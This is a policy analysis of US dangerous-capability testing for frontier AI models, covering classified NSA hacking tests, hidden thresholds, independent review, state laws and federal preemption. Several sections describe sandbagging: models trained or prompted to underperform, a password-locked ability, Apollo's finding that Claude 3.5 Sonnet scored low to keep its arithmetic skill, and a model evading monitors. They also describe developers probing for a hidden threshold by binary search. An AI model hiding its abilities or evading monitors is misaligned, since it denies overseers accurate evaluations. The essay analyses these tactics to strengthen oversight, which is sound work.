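There are good reasons to classify the hacking tasks themselves. A realistic task may depend on a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, so publishing it would help criminals. The choice of tasks could also show foreign governments which attacks the NSA fears and which it knows how to carry out. As with AILuminate's hidden prompts, developers can't train a model on tasks they haven't seen.

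Hiding the threshold also makes it harder for developers to evade. A developer that knew a model became "covered" at 50 per cent could weaken it just enough to score 49. If the threshold might be anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent, the developer would have to weaken the model much more to be sure of staying below it, and testers would be more likely to notice.

Developers could still work out roughly where the threshold is, because the framework lets them ask whether a model qualifies. Suppose a developer has versions of a model with many levels of ability and can estimate each one's score from its own hacking tests. It submits a mid-level version first, then a stronger or weaker one depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range of possible thresholds, so five answers would narrow a range of 100 points to about three. The government could prevent this by limiting how often a developer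 can ask.

These arguments don't apply to the framework's rules. Publishing who reviews a model, what information stays confidential and how a company becomes a trusted partner would reveal no software flaws. It would also make favouritism, one of Protect Democracy's main concerns, easier to spot. The group notes that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before.

### Who would catch a mistake?

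In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The director has to consult other officials, but they all work for the same government. The memo argues that nobody outside the government has both the expertise and the access to catch errors.

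Classified tests are likely to contain errors, judging by tests whose records people could check. An automatic scorer counted GPT-4o's flood of random data as a skilled attack, and the public knows this only because CAISI reviewed its own records and published what it found. In a classified test, the same error could give a model the wrong label, and the developer might never find out why.

CAISI may now publish less. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order.

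The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and then publish criteria for trusted partners.

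This proposal is practical because it adds a second opinion without making the tasks public, though it would take extra time and money, as the memo acknowledges. But the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. They could catch a faulty scorer but would do less to reassure people who suspect political favouritism.

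The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wants the test to be more open. It objects that the public won't learn the criteria, the companies involved or the reasoning behind any result.

### When a low score is good news

A developer may gain from a low score on a dangerous-capability test because a high score brings duties, whereas schools, banks and chatbot makers all want to do well on their tests. Under Executive Order 14409, those duties amount only to a request for early access and perhaps a month's delay. If a law blocked the release of high-scoring models, a low score could be worth billions of dollars.

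AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. It resembles a conscript failing an army medical on purpose to be sent home. School tests are a weaker comparison because pupils rarely gain by failing.

Whether a developer wants a high or low score depends on the score's consequences. Anthropic itself announced Mythos's hacking skills, and a company that sells security software might advertise the government's label.

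A model just above a threshold could fall below it by hiding very little of its ability. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent and a model can solve 55 of 100 hacking tasks. If it deliberately fails six of those 55, it scores 49 per cent and avoids the label. A tester who read all the records would find 51 failures, 45 of them genuine. It would be difficult to pick out the six deliberate ones, especially if the model made plausible mistakes.

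A developer could also lower the score, without any deception by the model, by submitting an early version or leaving on safeguards that make the model refuse to hack. The White House has asked companies for models as close to release as possible, which deals with the problem of early versions. But powerful models may then go untested earlier in development, when a company's own staff can already use them. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, proposes requiring companies to disclose any system with abilities at or above the relevant level, whatever its stage of development.

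### How hard the testers try

Proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability is much harder than proving that it has one. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it has the skill, but if it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time.

Results on InterCode-CTF, a public set of hacking puzzles, show how much testers' effort can matter. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that their models solved 29 per cent of the puzzles, and another group later reached 72 per cent. At the end of that year, Palisade Research reached 95 per cent using ordinary prompting, standard tools and several attempts per puzzle. Some of the increase came from newer models. But a government that had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated what an attacker could soon do with a publicly available model.

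The NSA employs some of the world's best hackers, who may well find more of what a model can do than a company's own testers could. But they have at most 30 days, and they work for an administration that opposes slowing American developers. Outsiders can't tell which matters more, because a low score on a secret test could mean either a weak model or weak testing. The NSA could publish how many attempts it allowed, how long its staff worked on each model and whether the safeguards were off, without revealing any of the tasks.

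### Models that hold back

A model can underperform because its developer wants it to. In a 2024 paper on sandbagging, Teun van der Weij and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so but still did well on general questions. The researchers also trained models to hide certain abilities until somebody typed a password. A dishonest company could use this method to pass a test and then sell the password to its customers.

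A model can also hold back without being told to. In an experiment published in December 2024, Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems and let it find a document saying that its developers would remove its skill at arithmetic if it scored above 50 per cent. The model got 34 per cent of the problems right, compared with 99 per cent when a high score was desirable. The set-up was artificial, since Apollo had told the model to pursue mathematical research, which gave it a motive to protect the skill. But the rule in the document worked almost exactly like a dangerous-capability threshold.

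It is difficult to catch a model that underperforms on purpose. In a 2025 exercise run by Britain's AISI and its partners, one team trained several models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team couldn't reliably identify them. Reading the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Extra training was the most effective way to recover the hidden skill, and a single correct example of the task was enough. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

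For a regulator, recovering the skill matters more than proving deceit, because the score after training is closer to what an attacker could achieve. The tester would need permission to train the model, though, and the order provides only for "access". A company may also have removed dangerous knowledge simply to make its model safer. But if the skill returns after one or two training examples, the removal was superficial and an attacker could reverse it too.

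These experiments used models that are now old. Newer ones are probably better at hiding things if they try, since GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. But they don't necessarily do it whenever they have a reason to. GPT-6.2 Astra didn't hide its hacking skills when it broke into AISI's hardest network.

### Proposals for a binding test

An executive order can invite companies to take part, but a compulsory test for private developers would need a law. Senator Cantwell's framework would have NIST write the standards and independent auditors check each model against them before release. NIST usually publishes its standards and takes comments on drafts, so developers would probably know what the audit covered, though the auditors could still keep their questions private.

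Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a different arrangement in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy offer standardised and classified tests. The department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to handling secrets. A developer that released an advanced model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill requires developers to take the tests but sets no pass mark, and it asks the department to recommend a permanent system to Congress later. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

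Cantwell's proposal makes a model's release depend on its test result, so a developer close to the limit would have a strong reason to make the model underperform on purpose. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill gives developers less reason to do this at first, though they would expect Congress to use their scores when it designed the permanent system.

The White House has so far preferred promises from AI companies. In late September, Trump and six of the companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The industry may also write its own standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let companies set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security. Its members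 would know the technology better than most officials, but like the companies that helped draft China's standard, they would have an interest in pass marks they could reach.

Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force will commission a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The task force is also planning a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. It didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

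### What the states require

Some states have passed binding laws, though these resemble the European code more than a common test. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

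These large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers.

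New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and like that law it requires large developers to publish their safety plans. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will supervise them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

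Neither state supplies test questions or a pass mark, so a developer can still choose tests that suit its model. However, a developer must follow any plan it has published, and it can be fined for making a false statement about the risks. This gives it some reason not to hide a bad result, but no reason to run tests that might produce one.

Axios reported in September that state laws also didn't cover an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, and that the White House framework had no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

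### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

If Congress passes a national standard, it will have to decide whether states can require more. It could set a federal floor, which is a minimum that states can add to, or a federal ceiling, which overrides stricter state laws so that a developer has to satisfy only one set of rules.

President Trump wants a single national standard. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override any that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill.

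Companies can fairly object to a floor, since 50 states could demand 50 tests, each with its own methods and paperwork. More tests also mean more sets of questions to keep secret. This would be harder for a small developer than for Google.

A ceiling would be riskier if the national test were poor. A state test with different questions could serve as an audit test of the federal one, much as NAEP did for the states' own school tests. If models did well on the federal behaviour test but badly on California's, there would be reason to investigate the difference. A ceiling that banned such tests would remove this check. Congress could keep it by setting one national pass mark for releasing a model while letting states run their own tests and publish the results.

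Secrecy would make even that arrangement difficult for hacking tests. California officials don't automatically have access to classified federal results, so they couldn't tell whether their own test covered something the NSA had missed or repeated its work. Congress could give a few state officials the necessary clearance, or have the NSA publish each model's result but not the tasks used to test it.
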